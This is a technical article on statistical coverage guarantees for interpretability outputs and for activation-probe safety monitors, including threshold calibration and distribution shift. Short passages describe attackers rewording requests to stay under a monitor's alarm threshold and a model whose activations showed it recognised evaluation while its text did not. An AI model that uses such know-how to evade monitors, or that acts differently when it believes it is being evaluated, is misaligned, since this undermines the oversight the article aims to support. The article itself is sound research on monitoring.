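# Coverage guarantees for interpretability outputs under distribution shift and adversarial inputs

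## What a coverage guarantee is and which interpretability outputs carry one

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses any predictive model to produce a set of answers that misses the true one at most a chosen share of the time. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their research group developed it in the 1990s. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of a patient who has one of four diseases, A to D. Where an ordinary classifier answers "B", a conformal predictor set to 95% confidence might answer "B or D", and the doctor can then order a test that distinguishes the two. The probability that such a set contains the true answer is its coverage, and a coverage guarantee is a proof that coverage is at least the chosen level. The proof assumes nothing about how good the model is and very little about the data.

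Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Its methods are largely heuristic, and researchers have begun to use conformal prediction and related tools to estimate error rates for the methods' results.

### The outputs

A feature attribution scores how much each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, contributed to the model's output. Users often see it as a heat map over an image. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025), for example, attaches a conformal guarantee to attributions. Any such guarantee needs an event that is checkable on held-out cases, such as the classifier giving the same answer when it receives only the highlighted pixels.

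A neuron label is a short description, such as "cat" or "shiny blue feather", of what makes one unit in a network respond. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) describes the general method. Researchers run the network on a collection of images, record the unit's activation (the number it computes) on each, and pick from a fixed list the concept whose presence best matches those activations. The same method labels a "feature", which is a direction in the space of many units' activations. The label can be wrong in ways that matter, as when a unit in a chest X-ray model is labeled "lung opacity" but responds to the markings of a particular hospital. Yan and colleagues offer a set of candidate concepts with a coverage guarantee, which they obtain by resampling the images (the bootstrap) rather than by conformal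 prediction.

A circuit is a set of internal network components that together produce a specific behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural-network verification to prove that a circuit agrees with the full model across a continuous region of inputs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) certifies that a circuit stays the same under a bounded number of edits to the dataset used to find it. These published guarantees are useful, but they differ from coverage guarantees because neither bounds the probability of an error on a new case drawn from deployment.

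A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a network holds and in which layer, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces how they later became safety monitors. A monitoring probe scores how harmful each request or each step of a model's work looks, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It adds little computation because it reuses activations the model has already computed. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) stresses that the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, has to be low, because a service that blocks too many legitimate conversations is unusable. The coverage guarantee for an alarm is therefore a limit on that rate.

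Demand for such monitors is growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a concern at Anthropic that more of its models' reasoning now happens without appearing in their written output, so monitors that read only text will catch less. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, presents a newer kind of output, a plain-language description of an activation. One language model is trained to write the description and another to rebuild the activation from it. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not explicitly reward faithful description. A coverage guarantee for these descriptions would first need a test of whether a description is right, which is the harder part of the problem.

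### Split conformal prediction

The most widely used version of the method sets aside some cases that played no part in training the model. These form the calibration set, and their true outcomes are known. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, lay out the procedure, which needs four steps once the user has chosen an error rate α:

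1. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number saying how badly outcome y fits input x, where larger means worse. For a classifier it can be one minus the probability that the model gives to label y.
2. Compute the score of each of the n calibration cases, using its true outcome.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, counting from the smallest. (The brackets mean "round up".) Call this threshold q.
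4. For a new input x, return every outcome y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the rank is ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.80, the set for a new image contains every label to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.20. If the classifier gives 0.55 to "fox squirrel", 0.25 to "grey squirrel" and less than 0.20 to every other label, the set contains only those two labels.

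An alarm works the same way, except that the calibration cases are all harmless and the score is the probe's output. The alarm fires when a new score exceeds the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores, and a new harmless case sets it off with probability at most 10%.

The "n+1" in the rank is needed to reach the target coverage. With 100 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the 90th smallest score gives coverage of only 90/101, or 89.1%, so the formula uses the 91st. When there is too little data, the rank exceeds the number of scores. With eight cases and the same α, for example, the rank is nine, but there is no ninth score. The threshold is then infinite, and the guarantee is vacuous because it holds only by including every possible outcome in the set or never firing the alarm.

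The proof that coverage is at least 1−α assumes that no two scores are equal and that the rank k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ is at most n.

1. The set contains the true outcome exactly when the new case's score, computed with its true outcome, is no larger than the kth smallest calibration score. This is the definition of the set.
2. That happens exactly when the new score is among the k smallest of all n+1 scores, the calibration scores and the new one together.
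3. **The new score is equally likely to occupy each of the n+1 ranks, so the probability of step 2 is k/(n+1). This line uses exchangeability.**
4. Since k is at least (n+1)(1−α), the probability is at least 1−α.

Exchangeability means that the calibration cases and the new case could be reordered without changing their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution and draws without replacement from a fixed pool are both exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives examples that fit neither description, so the condition is weaker than independence. Steps 1, 2 and 4 use only definitions and counting, so they hold for any data. If the code is correct and the guarantee still fails in deployment, step 3 must have failed.

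Step 3 can also fail before deployment if a researcher uses the calibration outcomes to choose the score. For example, if a researcher tries a probe on every layer of a network, keeps the layer with the fewest false alarms on the calibration set, and then calibrates on the same cases, the calibration scores will look better than the next score. Choosing the layer on separate data avoids this problem.

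The proof doesn't require the score to be informative. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are random noise, the set becomes a random sample of the labels, large enough to reach the promised coverage. Similarly, a probe whose output is unrelated to harm will, at α = 0.1, flag about 10% of harmless cases and about 10% of harmful ones. Its false-alarm guarantee still holds, so the detection rate, the share of harmful cases flagged, has to be measured separately.

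Conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction, recurs in work on monitors and explanations. Conformal prediction limits how often the set misses the truth, while conformal risk control keeps the expected value of a chosen loss at or below α. The loss must be bounded and must never increase as the set grows; one example is the fraction of true labels left out. The method tunes the threshold to meet a target slightly stricter than α on the calibration set. For losses between 0 and 1, with 1,000 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the average calibration loss must be at most 0.0991.

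Learn-then-test does not require the loss to move in one direction as the threshold changes. For each candidate threshold, it uses the calibration data to test the hypothesis that the error rate is above the target, and it keeps the thresholds for which it can reject that hypothesis after correcting for testing many at once. With a confidence that the user chooses, every threshold it keeps meets the target. If no threshold passes, it returns none, as happens with some targets for the robot-failure probe in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026).

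### What the guarantee leaves out

The probability in the proof is an average over the calibration cases, the new input and its outcome, all of which are random. Statisticians call this a marginal guarantee. At the 95% level, it means that sets produced in this way contain the truth for at least 95% of patients on average. Bellotti and Zhao interpret the set "B or D" as meaning that this patient has B or D with 95% probability, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

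Overall coverage can differ from coverage within a group. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Prediction sets that always contain the truth for A and never for B have 90% coverage overall. In the case of a monitor for cyber misuse, A might be ordinary users and B security professionals doing legitimate defensive work. A probe that flagged every harmless request from the professionals and none from anyone else would still have a false-alarm rate of 10%.

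Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that calibrating each group separately guarantees coverage within every group, provided the groups are fixed in advance and each case's group is known at the time of use. For a finite threshold, each group needs at least nine calibration cases at α = 0.1 and at least 99 at α = 0.01. A group that never appears in the calibration set gets an infinite threshold.

Coverage at each individual input would be a stronger guarantee, but in general no useful method can provide it. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when inputs vary continuously, so that no exact input has positive probability, a method that guarantees coverage at every input for every distribution must include each possible outcome, however absurd, with probability at least 1−α. Such a method can do no better than one that ignores the input and returns all outcomes with probability 1−α and none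 otherwise.

To see why, pick any input x and any outcome y, however implausible, and alter the true distribution by adding a tiny probability ε that the case is exactly (x, y). Under the altered distribution, the outcome at x is certain to be y, so the method must include y there with probability at least 1−α. The probability of any event determined by the n calibration cases differs between the two distributions by at most nε. As ε shrinks to zero, this difference vanishes, so the method must also include y with probability at least 1−α under the original distribution. If an explanation method is advertised with a guarantee "for this input", the guarantee must therefore rely on some further assumption, and a reader should ask what it is.

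Finally, the 90% is an average over the calibration sets that a developer might have drawn. A developer usually calibrates once and then deploys the resulting threshold for weeks or months, and the set actually drawn may give lower coverage. For independent cases without ties, true coverage in the example with 99 cases follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. About 46% of such calibration sets give true coverage below 90%, and about 6% give less than 85%. Angelopoulos and Bates report that with 1,000 cases, coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%.

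A more cautious threshold protects against an unlucky calibration set. With 99 cases, using the 94th smallest score instead of the 90th ensures that at least nine calibration sets in ten give true coverage of 90% or more. This stronger guarantee requires the cases to be independent, not just exchangeable. For alarms on AI agents, Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, adds that the independent harmless cases must also come from the same distribution as deployment.

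### How deployment can differ from calibration

That last condition rarely holds exactly, so in practice developers need to know whether a threshold keeps its guaranteed error rate on data that differ from the calibration data. This depends more on what they know about the difference than on how large it is.

The easiest case is a known change in the mix of inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a disease predictor calibrated on scans from 50% infants and 50% adults, then used where 5% of patients are infants. If the relation between scan and disease is the same in both places, this is a covariate shift. The density ratio, an input's probability density in deployment divided by its density in calibration, is 0.1 for infants and 1.9 for adults. These two ratios are enough to reweight the calibration scores and restore the guarantee.

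Often the ratio is unknown, but the developer can still justify a limit on how far the data have moved. A common measure of this distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Because such a limit doesn't identify which inputs have become more common, the developer has to prepare for the worst change it allows.

The form and size of a shift may also be unknown. Bellotti and Zhao distinguish selection bias, where the development data come from a different population, from population drift, where the population itself changes over time. Their example of selection bias is a credit model built on older, mostly male cardholders and applied to younger applicants, more of them women. Shift can occur even when the inputs stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*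 (2026) keeps the task fixed and varies only the model's quantization (the numerical precision of its weights) and temperature (the randomness with which it picks words). Across eight small language models and four datasets, these settings changed the scores enough that tests run under matched settings substantially overstated reliability in deployment. Reweighting inputs cannot fix this because the density ratio is one everywhere, so the developer needs fresh outcomes from deployment.

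A bounded perturbation changes individual inputs but not the population they are drawn from. Someone may alter an input after it is drawn, for instance by shifting every pixel slightly, but only up to a fixed distance called the perturbation budget. A robust method works out how far the score can move within that budget and sets its threshold accordingly.

Coverage is hardest to guarantee when someone chooses inputs to score below the threshold. An attacker who can query a monitor can keep rewording a harmful request until its score is low enough to avoid an alarm. Such requests do not come from any distribution the developer sampled, and they may lie well outside any perturbation budget.

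The monitored model can itself cause a distribution shift, even without an outside attacker. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where the model's activations indicated that it thought it was being evaluated, although its text gave no sign of this. If calibration cases come from evaluations, and the model computes or behaves differently when it recognises one, then calibration scores will differ from deployment scores. Collecting more evaluation cases would not fix this, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong distribution.

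## Stating exactly what an explanation guarantee covers

Two explanation methods can both claim 95% coverage but guarantee different things, even when the deployment data match the calibration data. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (Alkhatib and Lowry) highlights a region of an image and guarantees that the region preserves the classifier's prediction. Yan and colleagues provide a set of candidate labels for a neuron and guarantee that the set contains the right one. *CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) produces counterfactual explanations, which are small changes to an input that would alter the model's decision, such as a lower debt on a loan application. *Towards Modeling Uncertainties of Self-explaining Neural Networks via Conformal Prediction* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) and *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based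 Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) study models that first recognise human-named concepts, such as "stripes", and then use them to choose a label, such as "zebra".

| Output | Event with the stated probability | What is random | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution region | The classifier gives the same top class when it receives only the region | The calibration images and the new image | The classifier's own answer on the full image |
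| Neuron-label set | The best-matching concept on a fixed list is in the set | The probing images and their resampling | The concept most similar to the neuron over all images, which nobody observes |
| Counterfactual | The true outcome of a case from a small region of inputs is in that case's prediction set | The calibration cases and the new case | The recorded outcome |
| Concept set | The concepts present in a new input are in the set | The calibration inputs and the new input | Human annotations |

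"Coverage" has other meanings in this literature. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses it for the share of images to which an explanation applies, not the probability that the explanation is right.

### Regions that preserve a prediction

An attribution method scores every pixel but leaves open how many of the top-scoring pixels the classifier needs. Alkhatib and Lowry choose the cut-off by conformal calibration. Let R(τ) be the region made up of all pixels with an attribution score of at least τ, so that lowering τ enlarges the region. To test a region, they set every pixel outside it to zero, which after normalisation is the average colour of the training images. The region passes if the classifier's top class is the same as on the full image. Calibration then works as follows:

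1. For each calibration image, find σᵢ, the highest τ at which R(τ) preserves the prediction.
2. Choose a threshold σ* that a share of about 1−ε of the σᵢ reach or exceed, where ε is the permitted error rate.
3. For a new image, highlight R(σ*).

A high σᵢ means that a small region was enough, so higher is better, unlike with a nonconformity score. The method needs no human annotation because the classifier supplies the ground truth. Earlier conformal methods for explanations had to be calibrated against correct explanations, which rarely exist for images.

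Theorem 1 in the paper assumes independent images from one distribution. It bounds by ε the probability that the region leaves out a feature important for preserving the predicted class. Users will naturally take this to mean that fidelity, the share of new images whose region preserves the prediction, is at least 1−ε. The printed proof is a short chain of equivalences. Written out, the argument is:

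1. Let σ′ be the new image's own score, the highest threshold that preserves its prediction. By exchangeability, σ′ is below σ* with probability at most ε.
2. If σ′ is at least σ*, the highlighted region R(σ*) contains R(σ′), because a lower threshold keeps more pixels.
3. **R(σ′) preserves the prediction, so the larger region R(σ*) preserves it too.**

Step 1 is the usual conformal argument, but the printed version counts scores in the wrong direction and sets its threshold one rank too leniently. Both errors are easy to fix, and the second lowers coverage by only about 0.1 percentage points with the paper's smallest calibration set, which has 936 images.

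Step 3 is a more serious problem. It requires that keeping more pixels never undoes a preserved prediction, and nothing in the method ensures this. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler et al., 2026) shows why with a pair of texts: "great" is positive and "not great" is negative. Suppose a classifier correctly labels the review "not great, superb" as positive, and an attribution method gives "great" a score of 0.9, "not" 0.6 and "superb" 0.3. (A method can score "not" this high if it measures the size of a word's influence but not its direction.) The word "great" alone preserves the prediction, so σ′ is 0.9. If σ* is 0.5, the method highlights "not great", which the classifier labels negative. The proof still counts this as a success because σ′ is above σ*.

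Steps 1 and 2 establish that, with probability at least 1−ε, the highlighted region contains a smaller region that would have preserved the prediction by itself. But the user sees only the highlighted region and cannot tell where the smaller one is.

The proof works with a stricter score. If σᵢ is the highest τ at which R(τ) *and every larger region* preserve the prediction, step 3 is true by definition. Weinbauer and colleagues use a similar condition, deletion sufficiency, which requires every subset of the input that contains the explanation to preserve the prediction. The stricter score takes more computation and produces larger regions. Alkhatib and Lowry's code tries region sizes from the top 1% to the top 99% of pixels and keeps the highest threshold that preserves the prediction, even if lower thresholds don't. A developer who applies the stricter score on such a grid must also round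 the threshold for each new image down to that image's own grid, because the sizes in between are untested.

Another fix is to use learn-then-test and count a changed prediction as the error. This works even if errors do not become rarer as regions grow, but it requires independent calibration images.

### Fidelity without any shift

The gap in the proof would matter little if larger regions almost always preserved the prediction in practice. Alkhatib and Lowry's own experiments suggest that they often do not. They trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, on six datasets and explained its predictions with five attribution methods. Three of these, FastSHAP, GradientSHAP and KernelSHAP, estimate Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the pixels. The calibration and test images came from the same evaluation set, so there was no shift. These are some of the results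 at a nominal level of 95%, with pixels kept or removed one by one:

| Dataset and attribution method | Fidelity | Average share of the image kept |
|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, FastSHAP | 0.848 | 0.374 |
| Dogs and Cats, GradientSHAP | 0.787 | 0.884 |
| Flowers 102, GradientSHAP | 0.811 | 0.992 |
| Imagenette, KernelSHAP | 0.960 | 0.958 |

Chance can't explain the first three rows. With 2,924 calibration images and 1,001 test images, as for Imagenette, random variation in fidelity has a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points, and the FastSHAP shortfall is ten points. Nor are these isolated cases. On five of the datasets, the four methods other than KernelSHAP missed the target in 19 of 20 combinations, and the exception kept 99.6% of the pixels. (The published fidelity figures for the sixth dataset, Cards, appear to repeat FastSHAP results at other confidence levels.)

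The failure of step 3 is the likely cause, although the paper doesn't test for it. If the calibration and test images are exchangeable, about 95% of test images have some region, no larger than the highlighted one, that preserves the prediction. In the Flowers 102 row, the highlighted region itself did so for only 81%. So for roughly 14% of images, a smaller region must have preserved the prediction and the added pixels changed it. GradientSHAP kept over 99% of the image in that row, yet the predicted class still changed for almost one image in five. Presumably the few missing pixels, scattered across the picture, act as noise of a kind that wasn't in the classifier's training data.

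Alkhatib and Lowry also tested superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels that the method keeps or removes together. Fidelity on the same 20 combinations ranged from 0.905 to 0.970, with 12 below the target. This is an improvement, but the proof has the same gap, so a user would still have to measure fidelity on fresh images.

KernelSHAP comes near the target because it keeps about 95% of the image on average. On the Animals 10 dataset, the share of pixels kept has a mean of 0.948 and a standard deviation of 0.222. That is the largest standard deviation possible for a quantity between 0 and 1 with that mean, and it occurs only when every value is 0 or 1. KernelSHAP must therefore have kept the whole image in about 95% of cases and nothing, or almost nothing, in the rest. The guarantee is vacuous, since a rule that ignored the image could do the same.

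### Why a faithful region may not be a true explanation

On Dogs and Cats, KernelSHAP's region sizes follow the same all-or-nothing pattern. About 4% of regions are empty, yet the reported fidelity is 1, so the empty regions must also have "preserved" the prediction. This is possible because a two-class classifier labels even a blank grey image as a dog or a cat. When that label matches the one for the photograph, an empty region passes the test, even though a blank image is not an acceptable explanation of the prediction.

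Less extreme cases are harder to notice. For the chest X-ray model that responds to a hospital's markings, a region that covers both the lungs and the marking will preserve the prediction. A doctor who looks at this region will probably conclude, wrongly, that the model found something in the lungs, even though the fidelity guarantee holds.

The test also depends on what replaces the missing pixels. Alkhatib and Lowry list three options: a fixed baseline, random values that ignore the rest of the image, and values drawn to fit the pixels that remain. They test only a fixed baseline of zero, so the guarantee applies only to that replacement. In their abstract, they claim more broadly that the region preserves the prediction "regardless of the information carried by the excluded features".

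Proving that broader claim would need a different method. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) defines a set of features as sufficient only if the prediction stays the same under every change to the other features within a stated limit. Its algorithm starts with all the features, tries to drop them one at a time, and uses a neural-network verifier to check whether the rest still suffice. Adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, because fixing more features leaves fewer possible changes. This removes the monotonicity problem, but the resulting proof covers only one input and is not probabilistic.

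Weinbauer and colleagues show that an even stricter definition can be impossible to satisfy. They call a part of an input sufficient if every input that contains it receives the same label. In MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, 14% of the molecules are contained in a molecule with the opposite label. For these, even the whole molecule isn't a sufficient explanation. Such pairs occur in nine of the ten datasets they examined. Images of a fixed size avoid the problem because no image contains another, but this ensures only that the whole image is sufficient.

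Deletion tests have the opposite weakness, since explanations for some classes pass them automatically. If a graph has no cycles, no part of it has a cycle either, so a single node "explains" the label "acyclic" and passes every deletion test. A high score can therefore result from the class alone, regardless of the quality of the explanation.

Every test in this group compares a model's outputs on different inputs, so two networks that give the same output on every input will have the same fidelity for any given region, even if they compute that output in different ways. Fidelity can show that a region is enough to produce an answer, but a claim about mechanism needs evidence from inside the network, such as the effect of disabling the components thought to produce that answer.

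### Sets of neuron labels

A neuron label is a claim about part of the network. Yan and colleagues cannot use conformal prediction directly because no calibration set of correctly labelled neurons exists. They define the right label as the concept on a fixed list that is most similar to the neuron over the whole population of images. One measure of similarity is accuracy, the share of images on which the neuron is active and the concept present, or the neuron inactive and the concept absent. Their procedure resamples the probing images 100 times and labels the neuron each time. It then builds a set of concepts, adding the most frequent labels first, until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

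That 95 is a share of runs, not a coverage level. The coverage guarantee comes from a separate formula that depends on p, a bound on the probability that a single run picks the wrong concept. When the set accounts for exactly 95 runs, the formula in the main text gives the probability of at most four errors in 100 independent runs. This is 99.7% if p is 0.01, but only 44% if p is 0.05. (The last formula in the appendix swaps p and 1−p, which would make the guarantee almost zero for an accurate method.)

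Nobody can read p off the data, because it depends on Δ, the unknown lead of the right concept over the runner-up. For accuracy, the paper's bound works out as p = 2|C|·exp(−nΔ²/2), where |C| is the number of concepts on the list and n is the number of probing images. Take 1,198 concepts and 50,000 images, both sizes that appear in the experiments:

| Lead of the right concept | p | Guaranteed coverage |
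|---|---|---|
| 3 percentage points | less than one in a million | practically 100% |
| 2 percentage points | 0.11 | about 1% |
| 1 percentage point | bound exceeds 1 | none |

Leads this small are normal for specific labels, because the accuracies of two concepts that each appear in at most 1% of images cannot differ by more than two percentage points.

The formula also treats the runs as independent, but they all resample the same images. If the original collection happens to favour a wrong concept, nearly every resample will too, and the set may contain only that concept. A small set therefore shows that a label is stable without showing that it is right. Set size also varies with the network. For NetDissect, one of the two labelling methods tested, the set that accounts for 90% of runs contained 1.34 concepts on average for one network and 6.99 for another.

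The guarantee also assumes that the right concept is on the list. If "hospital marking" is missing, no set can include the true label of the neuron in the X-ray model. The right concept only has to match the neuron better than the others on the list do, so the match may still be poor.

A more modest theorem in the same paper is easier to defend. Without assuming any lead, it bounds how far the chosen concept's accuracy can fall below that of the best concept on the list. With the same 1,198 concepts and 50,000 independently drawn images, the gap is at most about 2.1 percentage points with 95% probability. This bound is weak for rare concepts, but every quantity in it is known.

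### Counterfactuals

The main difficulty with counterfactuals is that an algorithm searches for them, whereas conformal prediction assumes that cases arrive at random. Bilkhoo and colleagues look for the smallest change to an input after which the conformal prediction set contains only the desired outcome, for example "loan repaid". An ordinary conformal guarantee does not imply that this prediction would be right 95% of the time for applicants who make the change, because the search can lead to unusual inputs where the model is confidently wrong.

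CONFEX addresses this problem by calibrating locally. Its faster method, CONFEX-Tree, divides the inputs into small boxes and calibrates each one separately, to guarantee 95% coverage within every box. Strictly, the boxes should be fixed in advance, as with any groups, but CONFEX-Tree builds them from the calibration inputs.

Even with fixed boxes, average coverage over a box does not guarantee the same coverage for the counterfactual. Suppose a box contains 100 cases with two possible outcomes. For 90 of them, the prediction set contains both outcomes, so it cannot be wrong. For the other ten, it contains only the desired outcome, which is wrong for five of them. Coverage in the box is 95%, as required, but the search is limited to inputs like the last ten, where the set is wrong half the time.

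Generated counterfactuals have no recorded outcome, so coverage on them can't be measured. Bilkhoo and colleagues instead find the closest real test case to each input whose prediction set contains only the desired outcome, and check whether that outcome was correct. On a California housing dataset with a small neural network and a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 71% of these cases. CONFEX-Tree covered 100% with the smallest boxes but 69% with boxes four times as wide. Across three targets and nine box sizes, 24 settings produced cases to check, and coverage was below the target in 21 of them.

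According to the paper, the method works if the user chooses a suitable box size, and the results for the smallest boxes support this at the 90% and 95% targets. With those boxes, however, the average counterfactual at the 90% target was seven times as far from the original input as under ordinary conformal prediction, so a real applicant would need to make a much larger change. At the 99% target, no test case had a prediction set with only one outcome at any of the three smallest box sizes.

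### Concept sets

Concept-based models are a more natural fit for conformal prediction because people can annotate the calibration inputs. Qian and colleagues prove the usual conformal guarantee for the true concepts of a new input, which holds even for a "possibly incorrect" model. The guarantee therefore concerns the concepts in the picture, which may differ from those the model used. A set that includes "stripes" can be right about a photograph of a zebra even if the model recognised the animal by the grass behind it.

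Bortolotti and colleagues study models that derive the label from the concepts by a fixed logical rule. In a standard example, the model takes images of two handwritten digits and outputs their sum. Developers often train such models on the sums alone, and the models can learn to misread the digits in ways that still produce correct sums. Bortolotti and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut. On a benchmark that encourages such shortcuts, one model got 72% of the sums right but only 13% of the digit pairs. A conformal set for this model can be made large enough to include the true digits, but it will not show which digits the model in effect used.

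Set size can still serve as a warning. On the same benchmark, an earlier method reached 1.00 coverage by returning all 100 possible digit pairs, while the paper's method, COCOCO, returned about 12 pairs with 0.90 coverage. COCOCO builds a set of labels and a set of concepts, then removes any concepts that do not lead to a label in the label set and any labels that do not follow from the remaining concepts.

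This step lowers the guaranteed coverage. If the logical rule is correct, the revised concept set misses the true concepts only when the original concept set missed them (probability at most β) or the label set missed the true label (probability at most α). Coverage after the revision is therefore at least 1−α−β. With both sets at a nominal 90%, the guarantee is 80%, and measured concept coverage on three other datasets was 0.83 or 0.84. These results agree with the theorem but are lower than a reader who saw only "90%" would expect.

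The number of concepts matters for a similar reason. If ten separate sets each have 95% coverage, the guaranteed probability that all ten are right may be as low as 50%. To guarantee 90% jointly for the four concepts in a dataset of restaurant reviews, each set needs 97.5% coverage, which makes the sets larger. COCOCO's sets for these reviews contained 53 combinations of concepts on average, too many to be a usable explanation.

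### Questions to ask before considering shift

Anyone who has to issue or judge such a guarantee can check the following without knowing anything about deployment.

1. What is the event? It should fit into one sentence that begins "the probability that" and describe something observable on a held-out case. For an alarm on a model's activations this is easy: the probability that a new harmless case sets it off.
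2. Is the output that the user receives the one in the proof? If a procedure searches, filters or combines sets after calibration, the proof has to include that step.
3. Where does the ground truth come from, and can it be missing from the candidates? A guarantee about human annotations describes the input, and a guarantee about the model's own prediction will preserve its mistakes.
4. Does success at one threshold have to imply success at another? If so, the developer should either prove it or test every threshold in between.
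5. Which quantities in the formula are unknown? An unobservable lead or error rate makes the guarantee conditional, and the condition belongs in the same sentence as the percentage.
6. What coverage did the method achieve on fresh cases from the calibration distribution? With 1,000 calibration cases and 1,000 test cases, a valid 95% method will fall below 93% only about one time in fifty, so a larger shortfall points to an error in the proof, the code or the split.
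7. How large are the sets or regions on average? The benchmark to beat is a rule that ignores the input and returns everything 95% of the time.
8. What will the user conclude from the output? If the conclusion is about how the model works, the developer needs separate evidence for it, however high the coverage.

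## Calibrating an alarm on a model's activations and testing it on new traffic

The false-alarm guarantee for an alarm on a model's activations is easy to state, but it is harder to determine what counts as a case, how many cases the developer has, and whether later traffic resembles them. The procedure below follows Gao, who built it from older statistical tools and applied it to four monitors.

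1. Choose the unit on which an alarm costs something, such as a conversation or an agent's whole task.
2. Collect independent harmless units that played no part in training the probe.
3. Set the threshold so that, with a chosen confidence, the true false-alarm rate is within the budget.
4. Freeze the probe, the threshold and everything else that affects the scores.
5. Test once, on new units.

### The unit

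A probe often scores every request or action, but the harm from false alarms usually occurs once per task, when a person has to review the task or the system stops it. The false-alarm rate per task can be much higher than the rate per action. If a harmless task has ten actions, and each has an independent 5% chance of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%. With 20 actions, it is 64.2%.

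Alarms within one task are rarely independent, and without independence the rate per action only loosely limits the rate per task. For ten actions at 5% each, the rate per task can be anywhere from 5%, if the actions always set off the alarm together, to 50%, if no two ever do. More data on single actions cannot narrow this range. Calibration should instead use one score per task, the highest that any of its actions receives. The alarm goes off during a task exactly when this score exceeds the threshold, so calibrating on these scores controls the rate per task.

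The choice of unit also determines the sample size. Sixty actions from six conversations count as six units, because actions in the same conversation resemble each other. Images of factory products from the same batch also tend to look alike, and when they do, *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) recommends calibrating on whole batches or specimens.

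### The threshold and the minimum sample

An ordinary conformal threshold keeps its error rate only on average over calibration sets, so a developer who calibrates once needs a stricter one. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, give a rule for finding it. In their simulations, cross-validation was no substitute: about half of the thresholds it produced had a true false-alarm rate above the 5% target. The rule works as follows:

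1. Let m be the number of harmless calibration units. Set the threshold at the rth highest of their scores, and raise an alarm only when a new score is strictly higher.
2. Consider the top α share of scores in the whole harmless population. If there are no ties, the true false-alarm rate exceeds α exactly when fewer than r calibration units fall in that top share.
3. Each unit falls there independently with probability α. The probability that fewer than r do so is therefore the binomial sum of C(m, j)·αʲ·(1−α)ᵐ⁻ʲ over j from 0 to r−1.
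4. Choose the largest r for which this sum is at most δ, the accepted risk of an unlucky calibration set.

In Gao's equivalent form, the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta(r, m−r+1) distribution, and the certified rate for δ = 0.05 is that distribution's 95th percentile. Ties make the bound more conservative but still valid.

With 100 units, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the rule selects the fifth highest score as the threshold and certifies a false-alarm rate of at most 8.92%. The sixth highest would carry a 5.8% risk of exceeding the budget, slightly above the 5% allowed. Split conformal prediction would use the tenth highest. The extra confidence requires a higher threshold, which flags only about 5% of harmless units on average, half of what the budget allows, and also catches fewer harmful units.

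The strictest available choice is r = 1, which puts the threshold at the highest harmless score. The sum in step 3 then has a single term, (1−α)ᵐ, and setting it to at most δ gives the minimum sample:

m ≥ log δ / log(1−α)

| False-alarm budget | Harmless units needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers are about three times the minimum for an ordinary conformal threshold. With fewer units than these, no finite threshold qualifies and the monitor has to abstain. In the factory study's example, 150 normal images are too few to certify a 1% rate at 95% confidence. The lowest rate they can certify is about 2%.

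The minimum doesn't guarantee anything about detection, and it applies to only one threshold. A developer who calibrates five monitors at 95% confidence each can be only 75% confident in all five at once, unless they make each threshold stricter.

### Freezing and testing

The bound holds only for a fixed score, so changing the probe's layer, its weights or the way it averages activations after calibration invalidates the certificate. Gao recorded digital fingerprints of the thresholds before running the tests and kept failed runs on record, which makes later adjustments visible. A second test on the same data would be weaker evidence, because the developer might have changed the monitor in response to the first.

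Test requests also have to be new. In one of Gao's benchmarks, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the official training data, and 52 of those were in the calibration set. The overlap had little effect in this case. Detection at the 5% budget was 71.9% on the full test set and 70.6% on the 762 new requests.

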